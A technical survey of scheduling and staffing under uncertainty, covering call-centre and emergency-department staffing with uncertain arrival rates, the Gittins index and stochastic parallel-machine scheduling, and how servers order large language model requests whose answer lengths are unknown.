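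This relationship compares busy and quiet times at one centre, not centres of different sizes. The variance also includes differences between weekdays and between months, some of which a good forecast would predict, so the remaining uncertainty may be smaller. The length of a busy spell matters less in their model because it changes only the constant multiplying the power of R, not the exponent. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, a 2017 thesis, similarly adapts the Halfin–Whitt limit to random arrival rates and tests its approximation on health-care data.

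### Choosing the number of agents

How much of this variance a manager should cover depends on costs. Whitt (2005), in *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, starts by ignoring queueing noise, which turns the choice into a newsvendor problem. The best number of agents is then the quantile of the uncertain load at which the chance of having too few equals the cost of an agent divided by the value of serving one more call. That value includes the revenue and the avoided costs of callers waiting and hanging up.

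In Whitt's main example, each call served earns 1, an agent costs 0.7 for the duration of an average call, and lost calls and waiting time are both expensive. An extra agent is worth 6 when needed, so the manager should add agents until the chance of needing another falls to 0.7/6, or about 12%.

Callers in this example are willing to wait, on average, for as long as an average call lasts. The number of calls in progress or waiting then has the same distribution as the number of busy agents in a centre with unlimited staff, which makes it easy to compare plans. With the same costs and a normally distributed arrival rate that is uncertain by 10%, four plans give these average returns:

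| What the plan allows for | Agents, load 100 | Return | Agents, load 10,000 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source of variation | 100 | −4 | 10,000 | 590 |
| Queueing noise only | 112 | 12 | 10,119 | 850 |
| Uncertain rate only | 112 | 12 | 11,192 | 1,820 |
| Both | 117 | 13 | 11,198 | 1,820 |

At the crossover, allowing for either source of uncertainty alone gets most of the available return. In the large centre, allowing only for queueing noise loses more than half of the return, while ignoring queueing noise loses almost none. The large centre could plan almost on the mean when the call rate was known, but it needs a margin of about 12% when the rate is uncertain.

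Whitt's calculations show the same change with size. When the load is equally likely to be 100, 110 or 120, the best number of agents is 126, but the calculation that ignores queueing noise gives 120. When all the loads are ten times as large, that calculation gives 1,200, which is essentially optimal. The coefficient of variation is 7.4% in both cases, which puts the crossover at a load of about 180, between the two examples. Whitt also found that returns varied fairly little around the best staffing level, and that staffing for the average rate, with a margin for queueing noise, would not have done badly in the smaller example.

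Whitt presented this as an approximation supported by examples. Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) supply the theory for a single queue whose callers may hang up in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*. They prove that the size of the load relative to the coefficient of variation of the rate determines which source of uncertainty dominates. When the uncertain rate dominates, the usual square-root reasoning no longer holds, and a newsvendor calculation is surprisingly accurate.

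Georgia Tech's *Capacity Planning Service Systems Arrival Rate Uncertainty* (2008), an abstract for a talk by Bassamboo, describes how accurate the newsvendor answer is when the arrival rate is uncertain. As the centre grows, the extra cost of using this answer instead of the true optimum stays below a fixed amount, so it becomes negligible relative to the total cost. But if the manager knows the rate, the extra cost of ignoring queueing noise grows as the square root of the centre's size. The square-root margin is needed only when arrival rates are sufficiently predictable.

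Staff absences can produce the same kind of error. Whitt's model also treats the proportion of agents who turn up as random. If that proportion has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a centre that schedules 10,000 agents will typically have about 200 more or fewer than expected, which is twice the queueing noise.

### Requests that fail and return

Some of the load may be work that the system failed to complete the first time. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, models a language-model provider that responds to congestion by sending requests to a weaker model. Users who get a poor answer may try again. If each attempt fails and returns with probability q, independently of earlier attempts, the average number of attempts per task is

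M = 1/(1 − q)

The mean work per task is therefore M times the mean work per attempt. Sanabria calculates that the variance is M² times as large if attempt times are exponentially distributed. If q is 0.48, M is 1.92, so the mean nearly doubles and the variance rises by a factor of 3.7. If q is 0.9, the mean rises by a factor of 10 and the variance by a factor of 100.

If users retry immediately, the attempts on one task run back to back. With ample capacity, a task that needs several attempts is then equivalent to one long task, so the number of tasks in service is still Poisson. Its mean is M times as large and its standard deviation √M times as large, as the square-root rule already assumes. The safety margin therefore does not have to grow by M², even though the variance contains that factor. However, at the same load and capacity, the average total wait per task is M times as long as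 it would be if every task succeeded at the first attempt, because each task stays in service longer.

Uncertainty about q is harder to plan for. If q is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the load has a coefficient of variation of about 10%, even if the provider knows exactly how many new tasks will arrive. The error in q affects all tasks together, so it acts like an uncertain arrival rate and exceeds ordinary random variation at loads above about 100. Planning with the average q also underestimates the average load, because 1/(1 − q) is convex.

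Retries can make a faster model slower overall. In Sanabria's example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per request and never fails, while a weak one takes 60 but fails 60% of the time, and users retry after 80% of failures. Counting retries, the weak model averages 115 milliseconds per task. A system with 3,000 slots can complete 30,000 tasks a second with the strong model, so during a surge of 33,300 new tasks a second, its backlog grows by 3,300 a second. Switching everyone to the weak model lets the system complete 50,000 attempts a second, but 24,000 of those lead to retries, and the backlog grows by 7,300 a second.

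Sanabria proves that in such a case the backlog never clears while the surge and the weak model both continue. He also proves that, for sufficiently long surges and under stated conditions on demand and costs, switching selected users before the surge costs less than switching everyone once the system is full. Both proofs replace random arrivals and service times with their average rates. He conjectures that random variation would hurt the reactive policy, which keeps the system near its limit, and favour the one that acts early and leaves more spare capacity.

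Simulations with random arrivals, loosely based on five AI providers, are consistent with the conjecture. The reactive policy exceeded the delay limit in four of the five cases, and a policy optimised against the demand forecast exceeded it in none. This support is weak because the reactive policy can also do worse without noise. The simulations also assume immediate retries and exponential service times. Sanabria leaves delayed retries and heavy-tailed output lengths to later work.

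### Adding staff late

A larger margin is expensive because the centre pays for it every day, including quiet ones. Calling in extra agents once the day's rate is clearer, a form of recourse, can replace much of the margin. Whitt mentions it as another way to hedge. Ding and Koole (2022), in *Optimal call center forecasting and staffing*, study a centre that sets initial staffing under uncertainty and corrects it when a better forecast arrives. They show that choosing the initial level is again a newsvendor problem, in which the cost of the later correction replaces the cost of a shortage.

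When on-call agents are available, the best response to uncertainty can be to schedule fewer regular agents than the expected load requires, rather than more. For the centre with an expected load of 10,000, suppose that on-call agents cost 1.05 each, 50% more than the 0.7 for regular ones. A regular agent is then worth scheduling only if the chance of needing that agent is at least 0.7/1.05, or two thirds. The best number of regular agents is therefore about 9,570, down from almost 11,200 without on-call agents. Ignoring queueing noise, the average return rises from about 1,820 to 2,620, compared with 3,000 for a manager who knew the rate in advance. The variance still affects the decision, but adding the usual safety margin would now mean scheduling too many regular agents.

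Hospitals already use this arrangement for nurses. Hu, Chan and Dong, in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, describe emergency departments that set a base level of staff weeks ahead and can add more expensive surge staff a few hours before a shift. Their main model assumes that the later forecast predicts the arrival rate exactly. If uncertainty about the rate grows faster than √R, the saving from surge staff grows as fast as the uncertainty does. If the uncertainty grows more slowly than √R, the saving becomes small compared with √R, because surge staff cannot be called in and sent home quickly enough to follow minute-to-minute fluctuations.

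A contractor who takes individual calls can respond faster than that. The 2014 paper *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* combines a square-root margin for the centre's own staff with a threshold rule for sending calls to the contractor.

At NewYork-Presbyterian's Columbia emergency department, Hu and colleagues estimated that uncertainty about the rate grows as the load to the power 0.769, well above the square root's 0.5. Their base forecast used only the day of the week and whether the shift was day or night. The later forecast added information such as the weather, patients' other illnesses and current crowding. In detailed simulations of the department, the two-stage policy cut annual staffing costs by 10–16%, or $2–3 million. The 16% saving was relative to a newsvendor plan with no surge staff, and average waits stayed under 30 minutes.

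## Ordering jobs whose length is unknown

A planner who cannot add capacity may still be able to reorder the work. Suppose several jobs are waiting and the planner wants to minimise the sum of their completion times, and therefore the average. If the planner knows every job's length, it is best to run the shortest job first. If the planner knows only a distribution for each length, the mean-based plan is to run the job with the shortest expected length first.

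### One machine without interruption

On a single machine that must finish every job it starts, running jobs in order of mean length, shortest first, minimises the expected sum of their finishing times. To see why, suppose job X runs immediately before job Y. Swapping them makes X finish later by the length of Y and Y finish earlier by the length of X. Every other job finishes when it did before, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. On average, the swap changes the sum by the mean of Y minus the mean of X, so it helps whenever Y has the shorter mean. Repeating such swaps puts all the jobs in order of their means.

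Rothkopf (1966), in *Scheduling with Random Service Times*, showed that certain scheduling problems with random lengths reduce to equivalent problems with known lengths. One is the weighted version, in which an hour's delay matters more for some jobs than for others. The scheduler divides each job's weight by its expected length and runs the job with the highest ratio first. A job expected to take 10 hours with a weight of 3 goes before a job expected to take 5 hours with a weight of 1.

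Variance does not raise the expected sum of completion times here. With five jobs, the length of the first counts five times, the length of the second four times, and so on, so the sum is linear in the lengths and its average depends only on their means. If jobs arrive at random over time, however, variance lengthens the average wait, as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula shows. Observing how long earlier jobs take does not help in ordering the rest, as long as the lengths are independent.

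### Interrupting a job that turns out to be long

Suppose job A takes 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 100 hours otherwise, so its mean is 10.9 hours. Job B always takes 8 hours. If jobs can't be interrupted, the expected sum of completion times is 8 + 18.9 = 26.9 hours with B first and 10.9 + 18.9 = 29.8 hours with A first.

If the scheduler can pause a job at any time and resume it later without losing work, the best plan is to run A for one hour and switch to B if A is unfinished. With probability 0.9, A finishes after 1 hour and B after 9, for a total completion time of 10 hours. Otherwise, B finishes after 9 hours and A after 108, for a total of 117. The expected total is 20.7 hours. Knowing A's length in advance would reduce it only to 20.6.

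The general rule uses a number called the Gittins index. For each job, the scheduler considers every point at which it would be possible to give up, and finds the smallest value of this ratio:

expected work until the job finishes or the scheduler gives up / probability that the job finishes by then

*Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k* (2023) describes a job's Gittins index as the expected effort per completed job. The scheduler always runs the job with the lowest index and updates the index as the job runs. Some works use the negative or reciprocal of this index instead.

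For job A, giving up after one hour gives 1/0.9, or about 1.1 hours, while never giving up gives 10.9. A's index is the lower value, 1.1. B's index is 8, so A goes first. If A is unfinished after an hour, it certainly needs 99 more, and its index rises to 99. B then runs to the end, because its index falls as its remaining work shrinks.

Sevcik (1974) gave an early version of the rule in *Scheduling for minimum total loss using service time distributions*. Moseley, Newman and colleagues (2025) state the optimality theorem in *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling*. On one machine, no policy without advance knowledge of the lengths has a lower expected sum of completion times than this rule. The theorem assumes that all jobs are present at the start, their lengths are independent, switching between jobs carries no penalty, and the scheduler knows the correct distributions.

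*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains why the rule minimises the expected sum of completion times. For any given number of jobs, the rule minimises the expected time until that many have finished, and adding up those times gives the sum. On average, the first job in the example finishes after 1.8 hours under the rule, compared with 8 if B goes first, and the last finishes after 18.9 hours in any order. The rule also minimises the mean time from arrival to completion when jobs arrive as a Poisson process, if they are independent draws from the same population and the machine can keep up. Some schedulers for language-model requests use versions of it.

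Two jobs with the same mean and variance can have different indexes. Suppose job C takes 1 or 19 hours with equal probability, and job D takes 7 hours with probability 0.9 and 37 hours otherwise. Both have a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 9, but C's index is 2 and D's is about 7.8. If the other waiting job takes exactly 5 hours, the scheduler should try C before that job and D after it.

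The mean is still enough for ordering some jobs. If a job becomes more likely to finish in the next minute the longer it has run, there is never a reason to give up on it. Moseley and colleagues note that shortest expected job first is optimal when every job is of this kind, even if the scheduler can interrupt jobs.

### When the distribution is slightly wrong

Suppose A's short outcome takes 61 minutes, but the scheduler assumes it takes 60. After an hour, the scheduler concludes that A needs another 99 hours and switches to B, even if A has only one minute left. The expected sum rises to 27.9 hours, which is worse than running B first and never interrupting either job.

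Moseley and colleagues prove that with many jobs of this kind, the expected sum can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of jobs, however small the relative error. Shortest expected job first is much less sensitive to such errors, because a small error in the lengths changes their means only slightly.

Their remedy is to let a job run slightly longer before interrupting it. If the predicted distribution is within a factor α of the true one, in a sense they define, the scheduler runs the job for α times as long as the original rule would have allowed. The expected sum is then at most α⁶ times the best possible. In the example, α is 61/60, so the scheduler waits one more minute and the expected sum returns to 20.7 hours. The theorem alone guarantees only that the sum will be within about 10% of the optimum.

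A scheduler can also estimate the index from past jobs. *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) proves that a suitable estimate leads to an optimal policy as the number of past jobs grows. The proof first allows interruptions only at fixed intervals, then shortens those intervals as the sample gets larger.

### Paying to learn a job's length

Some machines cannot interrupt a job but can inspect it first. Rozhoň (2026), in *Test or Run?*, studies a machine that can spend one unit of time to learn a job's exact length. Imagine 1,000 jobs like A, each taking 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 100 hours otherwise, and a test that takes one hour. The average completion times are:

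| What the scheduler does | Average completion time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Runs every job to the end, untested | 5,455 |
| Tests every job, runs short ones at once and long ones last | 1,555 |
| Tries each job for an hour and sets it aside if unfinished | 1,055 |
| Knows all the lengths in advance | 1,005 |

Testing jobs removes most of the delay. Interrupting them removes more, because an hour's trial finishes a short job, while an hour's test only identifies it as short. A test that took less than about five minutes would reduce the delay more than the trial does.

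Rozhoň's rule for tested jobs resembles the Gittins index. For each possible cut-off, the scheduler divides the expected work, including tests, by the expected number of jobs completed immediately after their tests. It chooses the cut-off that makes this ratio smallest. For these jobs the smallest ratio is (1 + 0.9)/0.9, or about 2.1 hours. The scheduler runs a tested job at once if it is shorter than that and otherwise postpones it.

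Testing has no value if the ratio is at least the mean length of an untested job. If a test takes one hour and jobs are equally likely to take 9 or 11 hours, the ratio is 11 hours and the mean is 10, so the scheduler should run the jobs untested. With two equally likely lengths, a one-hour test is worthwhile only if each length differs from the mean by more than two hours.

The scheduler can learn the distribution from a small random sample of the jobs. Rozhoň proves that if job lengths have a fixed upper limit, the resulting policy is asymptotically as good as any competitor on every set of jobs. This holds even against a competitor who knows all the lengths but not which job has which.

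Rozhoň also considers a one-hour step that may make a job faster. Each job takes u hours without the step and an unknown time of at most u hours after it. If the step reveals the new length, the best deterministic method stays within a factor of about 1.86 of a scheduler with complete knowledge, however large u is. If the new length stays hidden, the worst-case factor grows like the square root of u. In a hard case with u = 100, one job in ten still takes 100 hours after the step and the others take none. The average is 10 hours, but the scheduler cannot tell which jobs to leave until last.

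### Several machines

With several identical machines and known job lengths, shortest job first is still optimal. When lengths are random and jobs can't be interrupted, sorting by mean length can give the wrong order. *Minimizing Completion Times of Stochastic Jobs on Parallel Machines is Hard* (Moseley, Pruhs and colleagues, 2026) lists the main exceptions. Shortest expected job first is optimal if all lengths are exponentially distributed, or if the jobs can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the one before to exceed any given length.

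Suppose two machines share 20 safe jobs, each taking exactly 1 hour, and 50 risky ones. A risky job finishes at once with probability 0.999 and takes 1,100 hours otherwise, so its mean is 1.1 hours. The mean-based plan runs the safe jobs first, which gives an expected sum of completion times of about 686 hours. Running the risky jobs first gives about 217. On a single machine, the mean-based plan is right, with an expected sum of 2,613 hours against 2,713.

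The difference arises because a long job on one of two machines leaves the other free to run the remaining jobs. Once a job outlasts all the others, making it longer delays none of them. The mean includes all 1,100 hours, so it greatly overstates how much a risky job delays the others.

Theorists measure a policy by its approximation guarantee, the largest factor by which its expected total weighted completion time can exceed that of the best policy that also doesn't know the lengths in advance. For shortest expected job first, including the weighted version, the guarantees depend on Δ, the largest squared coefficient of variation of any job's length. In 1999 Möhring, Schulz and Uetz proved a guarantee of 1 + (1 + Δ)/2. Jäger and Skutella (2018) improved it in *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling*, and their strongest version is 1 + (1 + Δ)/6 when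 Δ is at least 1.

| Δ | 1999 guarantee | 2018 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known lengths) | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.83 |
| 999 (the risky jobs above) | 501 | 168 |

In the simplest form of their proof, Jäger and Skutella first suppose that a job's weight grows with its actual length. The order based on means is then the one that the rule for known lengths would choose, whatever the lengths turn out to be, so the guarantee of 1.21 applies. Returning to the original weights adds a term proportional to each job's variance, because a long job also finishes later. The possible error therefore grows with Δ.

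A better proof could not remove this dependence on Δ. *Stochastic scheduling with Bernoulli-type jobs through policy stratification* (Antoniadis, Hoeksma and colleagues, 2025) cites examples in which shortest expected job first performs worse than the optimum by a factor proportional to Δ. Assigning every job to a machine in advance can be equally bad, even when all the jobs have the same distribution of lengths, because some machines get several long jobs while others stand idle.

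Ranking each job by its whole distribution does not solve the problem either. Eberle, Fischer and colleagues prove in *On Index Policies for Stochastic Minsum Scheduling* that no such ranking has a guarantee that holds for all distributions, even with only safe and risky jobs. The right order depends on how many jobs of each kind are waiting. When all the safe jobs are identical and all the risky jobs are identical, their method uses these numbers to choose which kind to run first, then runs all jobs of that kind before the others. In *Stochastic Scheduling of Heavy-tailed Jobs*, Im, Moseley and Pruhs (2015) handle general distributions with an order based on both a job's expected length and its chance of being very long. Their guarantee does not depend on Δ, but it weakens as the numbers of jobs and machines grow.

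If the scheduler can interrupt jobs, the bound no longer depends on Δ. A policy based on Gittins indices is within a factor of two of the optimum on parallel machines.

### Jobs that finish at once or block a machine

Much recent work concerns jobs like the risky ones above, which either finish at once or take a fixed time, with the outcome known as soon as they start. Antoniadis and colleagues regard them as the core of the difficulty, because the only uncertainty is how long the next job will block its machine. An optimal scheduler never leaves a machine idle to find out whether one of these jobs, running on another machine, is short, because it already knows. With other kinds of job, waiting to find out can be the best choice.

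Even if each job has only two possible lengths, finding the exact optimum is probably infeasible for large problems. Moseley, Pruhs and colleagues prove that computing either the optimal expected cost or the expected cost of shortest expected job first is at least as hard as counting the subsets of a list of items that fit within a weight limit. In their construction, each of several jobs is equally likely to be short or long, so every combination is equally likely, and the difference between two expected costs gives the count.

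Estimating the expected sum is much easier. A formula in *A QPTAS for Stochastic Scheduling of Bernoulli Jobs* (Hwang, 2026) implies that about 310,000 simulations would estimate it to within 5%, with 95% confidence, for the 70 jobs above.

Hwang also gives a simple rule that adapts when jobs turn out to be long. On two machines, each waiting job's score is its probability of being long times its own length or that of the longest job so far, whichever is smaller. The job with the lowest score goes first, and ties go to the job least likely to be long. In the example all scores start at zero, so the risky jobs go first. If one of them turns out to be long, the remaining risky jobs score 1.1 and the safe ones score 1, so the scheduler switches to the safe jobs. The expected sum is about 215 hours. A version for any number of machines guarantees an expected sum of at most that number times the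 optimum, which is twice the optimum here.

Hwang's main result, from October 2026, is an approximation scheme, a method that comes as close to the optimum as the user asks. It works for any number of machines and any mixture of lengths, provided every job either finishes at once or takes its fixed time. Antoniadis and colleagues already had a scheme for jobs with a limited number of lengths, but for arbitrary lengths their approximation guarantee worsened with the logarithm of the number of jobs.

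The new scheme rounds the times at which machines become free. To get within 10% of the optimum, it might keep a machine that has run a 100-hour job unavailable until the next multiple of 10 hours. Stretching every starting time in an optimal schedule by 10% leaves enough room for this delay, so the rounding makes the result at most 10% worse. It also reduces the number of situations the computer must compare.

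The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the number of jobs but more slowly than an exponential. For 1,000 jobs and a 10% tolerance, the bound is 2 raised to a power in the thousands, before any constant factor, so it offers no practical guarantee at that size. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time method can stay within a constant factor of the optimum for any number of machines.

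Hwang also proves that on two machines any order fixed in advance can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs, but the constant in this bound is so small that the factor exceeds 1 only for more than 10²³⁰ jobs. In the example with 70 jobs, adapting the order saves about 2 hours out of 217, while replacing the mean-based order with a better fixed one saves about 470.

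## Ordering requests to a large language model

A service that runs a large language model has to order requests that compete for shared processors, without knowing how long each answer will be until the model finishes it. The scheduling rules for ordinary machines only partly apply, because one processor works on many requests at once and each request takes up more memory the longer it runs.

### Why one long answer delays others

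A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one at random. The answer ends when the server draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for every token of the prompt and the answer. This key-value cache is held in the processor's memory and grows with each token, and the server frees it only when the answer ends.

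The processor handles a batch of requests together and adds one token to each answer at every step. When an answer ends, a waiting request can take its place. Suppose the batch has room for two requests and twelve arrive together: two that need 1,000 steps each, followed by ten that need 50 each. Popular serving software runs requests in order of arrival by default, so these would finish after 1,125 steps on average. Running the short ones first cuts the average to 333 steps, although the long ones then finish after 1,250 steps instead of 1,000.

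Memory makes long answers more expensive still. Gan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SageSched*, add up the tokens that a request holds in memory over all its steps. For a prompt of I tokens and an answer of O tokens, the total is about

cost = O²/2 + I × O

They find that computing work follows the same pattern, because each step looks back over all the earlier tokens. With a 100-token prompt, a 100-token answer takes 15,000 units of work and a 1,000-token answer takes 600,000, or 40 times as much.

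The squared term makes the cost convex in the answer's length, so by Jensen's inequality the expected cost is at least the cost of an answer of average length. It is twice that cost if the prompt is very short and the coefficient of variation of the answer's length is 1. Two requests with the same mean length can therefore have different mean costs, and even a scheduler that ranks requests by mean cost needs the variance of their lengths.

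### How much answer lengths vary

In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to generate 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The coefficient of variation of answer length for a single prompt averaged 1.09. It was lowest for code and other structured output, at 0.87, and was 1.35 for conversation and role play. On average across prompts, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median and the 99th was 10.8 times.

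Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found much less variation. They ran nine prompts 20 times each on two models and got coefficients between 0 and 0.47. Some of the lowest values came from reasoning problems on which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Cutting answers off at the same length hides their variation.

A third measurement is closer to the second. For *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated 16 answers per prompt on two models, one of them the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For a typical prompt, answer lengths differed from their median by an average of 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and the kind of task. If lengths followed a bell curve, the coefficient of variation would be about 0.14 to 0.23. However, in six example prompts the longest answer was two to four times the median length, and the standard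 deviation gives such answers more weight than an average deviation does.

Small samples explain part of the gap. Twenty runs have an 82% chance of containing none of the longest 1% of answers, but only a 12% chance of containing none of the longest 10%. Most of the small samples should therefore also have shown a 90th percentile several times the median. Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, probably don't explain the gap, because Li and colleagues used 0.6 and Zheng and colleagues trained their scheduler at 0.7.

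The choice of prompts probably matters more. Answers to the chatbot prompts averaged 177 tokens, and a vague request can produce either a sentence or a page. Li and colleagues measured answers that ran from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and some of the random variation in a long answer may cancel out.

A later result suggests that 1.09 is too high for some models. In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) predicted answer lengths for prompts from the same collection, using a slightly newer Llama model of the same size. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the length of a single answer. A correlation this high would be hard to achieve if answers to the same prompt usually varied as much as Zheng and colleagues found.

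### Where a heavy tail could come from

Zheng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for very long answers. If every run has the same fixed probability p of ending at each token, the chance that an answer exceeds n tokens falls exponentially with n. But if p differs between runs, for instance because the model sometimes gives a detailed explanation, the distribution of lengths can have a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding n tokens is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the possible values of p. If p were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this average would be 1/(n + 1), and the mean length would be infinite.

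More generally, they prove that the tail falls as a power of n if very small values of p are common enough. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the first few tokens fix p for the rest of the run, so it shows how heavy tails could arise but doesn't establish that real answers have them.

For scheduling, Zheng and colleagues model the length of each prompt's answers with a log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. The log-t distribution passed a standard test of fit for 90.6% of prompts, compared with 60.3% for the log-normal. Its tail falls more slowly than any power of the length, so it is even heavier than their theorem predicts. It has no finite mean unless the server limits the answer's length.

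The mean that the scheduler uses therefore depends on the limit. For a prompt whose answers have a median of 100 tokens and a 90th percentile of about 480, the mean under the log-t distribution is about 190 tokens with a limit of 1,000, 222 with a limit of 2,000 and 297 with a limit of 8,000. A rule that ranks requests by their means would put a request that always takes 250 tokens after this one if the limit is 2,000 and before it if the limit is 8,000.

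### Adding a penalty for the tail

The scheduler that Zheng and colleagues propose lets every answer run to the end once it starts, and only chooses which request starts next. A small language model reads each prompt and predicts the centre and spread of its length distribution. From these the scheduler calculates the capped mean and the CVaR, here the average length of the longest tenth of answers. It gives each request the score

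score = mean + β × CVaR

and starts the request with the lowest score. The weight β is 0.1 when few requests are waiting and rises with the queue, to 0.5 when the queue is at least five times the maximum batch size. To stop long requests from waiting forever, the scheduler also reduces a request's score by 10% for every 30 seconds it has waited.

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the uncertain request above has a mean of 222 and a CVaR of about 1,150. When β is 0.1, it scores about 340 and goes ahead of a request that always takes 400 tokens, which scores 440. When β is 0.5, the uncertain request scores about 800 and the 400-token request scores 600, so the uncertain request goes second. An unexpectedly long answer could delay more requests when the queue is longer.

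Zheng and colleagues tested the method on chatbot requests arriving at 100 a second. They measured latency per token, which is a request's total time divided by the number of tokens in its answer. Serving requests in order of arrival gave about 3.2 seconds per token. Of the two earlier schedulers they compared, SSJF predicts one length per request and averaged 1.95, while LTR predicts only which answers will be longer than others and averaged 1.55. Their own method averaged 0.67. They also removed or changed parts of it:

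| Distribution and score | Mean latency (seconds per token) | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log-t, mean only | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Log-t, mean + 0.1 × CVaR | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| Log-t, mean + 0.3 × CVaR | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Log-t, mean + β × CVaR (full method) | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Log-normal, mean + β × CVaR | 1.63 | 3.37 |

Ranking by the mean alone accounts for 0.80 of the 0.88 seconds that the full method saves compared with LTR. The tail penalty accounts for the other 0.08 seconds, a figure for which Zheng and colleagues give no margin of error. The penalty helps slower requests more, cutting the 90th percentile by about a fifth. But it does not make up for a bad forecast, since the scheduler did slightly worse than LTR when it used the log-normal fit with the same penalty.

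If the scheduler can't interrupt answers and the goal is to minimise the average completion time, it can still order requests by their mean length, but estimating that mean well depends on knowing the spread. The uncertain request has a median of 100 tokens, but its long tail makes its mean more than twice as high. Predicting the median, as one of the methods of Wang and colleagues does, gives the smallest average error in tokens. However, it would put this request ahead of one that always takes 150 tokens, which is the wrong order because the uncertain request has the higher mean.

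It is less clear why penalising the tail should help, since running risky jobs first can be better when there are several machines. Zheng and colleagues justify the penalty mainly by prediction errors, because a long answer that the scheduler mistakes for a short one delays every request behind it. Memory may be another reason, since a wider spread of possible lengths raises a request's expected memory use even when its mean length stays the same.

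The best fixed value of the weight β rose with load, from 0.1 at 10 requests a second to 0.5 at 100 and 200. At the lowest rate, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased latency from 0.05 to 0.09 seconds per token.

The main test also favours short answers in two ways. First, it divides waiting time by the answer's length, so a one-minute wait counts as 6 seconds per token for a 10-token answer but 0.1 for a 600-token one. Second, it sent 100 requests a second, which badly overloaded the server. Even under the full method, users waited an average of 48 seconds for the first token, compared with about 128 seconds when requests were served in order of arrival.

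### Trying uncertain requests first

SageSched, a scheduler built by Gan and colleagues, can interrupt an answer and resume it later, which changes what it should do with an uncertain request. It searches the 10,000 most recent requests for prompts similar in meaning to the new one and uses the lengths of their answers as the forecast distribution. It converts each length into a cost with the formula above, calculates the request's Gittins index from the distribution of costs, and runs the requests with the lowest indices. As an answer grows, SageSched updates the index at intervals, because updating it after every token would be slow and could make two similar requests swap places repeatedly.

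Suppose one 100-token prompt produces a 50-token answer with probability 0.8 and a 2,000-token answer otherwise, while another of the same length always produces 300 tokens. The first request has a mean answer length of 440 tokens, so a mean-based plan runs it second. The tail penalty widens the gap, giving it a score of at least 640 against 330 for the predictable request. But its Gittins index is only about 7,800, against 75,000 for the predictable request, so SageSched runs it first. If the answer continues past 50 tokens, its index eventually rises to about 2.2 million, and the scheduler can set it aside. Being able to interrupt the request turns the spread in its answer length from a reason to delay it into a reason to try it early.

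Gan and colleagues tested SageSched with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) on a mix of chat, summarisation and document-writing requests. On the larger model, at 8 requests a second, its mean completion time was 28.7% better than that of TRAIL, which predicts the remaining length again after every token and was the best of the five alternatives. This gain comes from the whole system, including its forecasts and cost formula. In separate tests, ranking by Gittins index gave shorter completion times than ranking by mean cost, and updating the index during generation shortened them further.

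They also replaced a fifth of each forecast distribution with uniform noise, which slowed the Gittins rule less than it slowed ranking by the mean. The small errors that Moseley and colleagues warn about do most harm when the scheduler stops many jobs just before they would have finished. Answer lengths are probably too spread out for that to happen often.

The optimality theorem for the Gittins index assumes one machine and interruptions with no overhead, so it does not cover a processor that serves requests in batches. Gan and colleagues consider the overhead of interruptions negligible with recent techniques. Zheng and colleagues found otherwise when they tested TRAIL. It was slightly faster than their own method at up to 40 requests a second, but much slower at 60 or more because the server kept discarding and rebuilding parts of the cache.

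### Protecting the slowest requests

A scheduler that knows the length of every request can minimise the mean completion time on one machine by always running the request with the least work left. But new short requests can repeatedly overtake a long one. In a small example by Li and colleagues, this rule and order of arrival both give a mean of 6.5 steps, but the slowest request takes 11 steps under this rule and 9 in order of arrival.

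In queueing theory, the best order for limiting extreme delays depends on the tail of the job-length distribution. If the tail is heavy, favouring short jobs also helps to limit extreme delays, because otherwise many jobs get stuck behind a huge one. If very long jobs are rare enough, running jobs in order of arrival limits extreme delays well, while running the job with the least remaining work can be about as bad as any policy for such delays. Length limits bring language-model requests closer to the second case.

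Li and colleagues predict no lengths. Their scheduler starts from order of arrival and gives each request a head start that shrinks as the request gets longer. It runs the request with the smallest value of

arrival time − (1/γ) × ln(1 / (1 − e^(−γw)))

where w is the number of tokens in the prompt or generated so far, whichever is larger. With γ equal to 0.0001, and time measured in the same units as w, the head start is about 36,800 at 256 tokens, 16,900 at 2,048 and 4,600 at 10,000. A request at 256 tokens therefore overtakes one at 2,048 only if it arrived less than about 19,900 units later. A larger γ brings the rule closer to order of arrival. The scheduler adjusts γ continually, using the gap between the 95th and 99th percentiles of recent completion times.

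To limit interruptions, the scheduler recalculates a request's priority only when its answer reaches 256 tokens, 512 tokens, 1,024 tokens and so on, and leaves the request running in between. It can therefore interrupt a 10,000-token answer at most six times.

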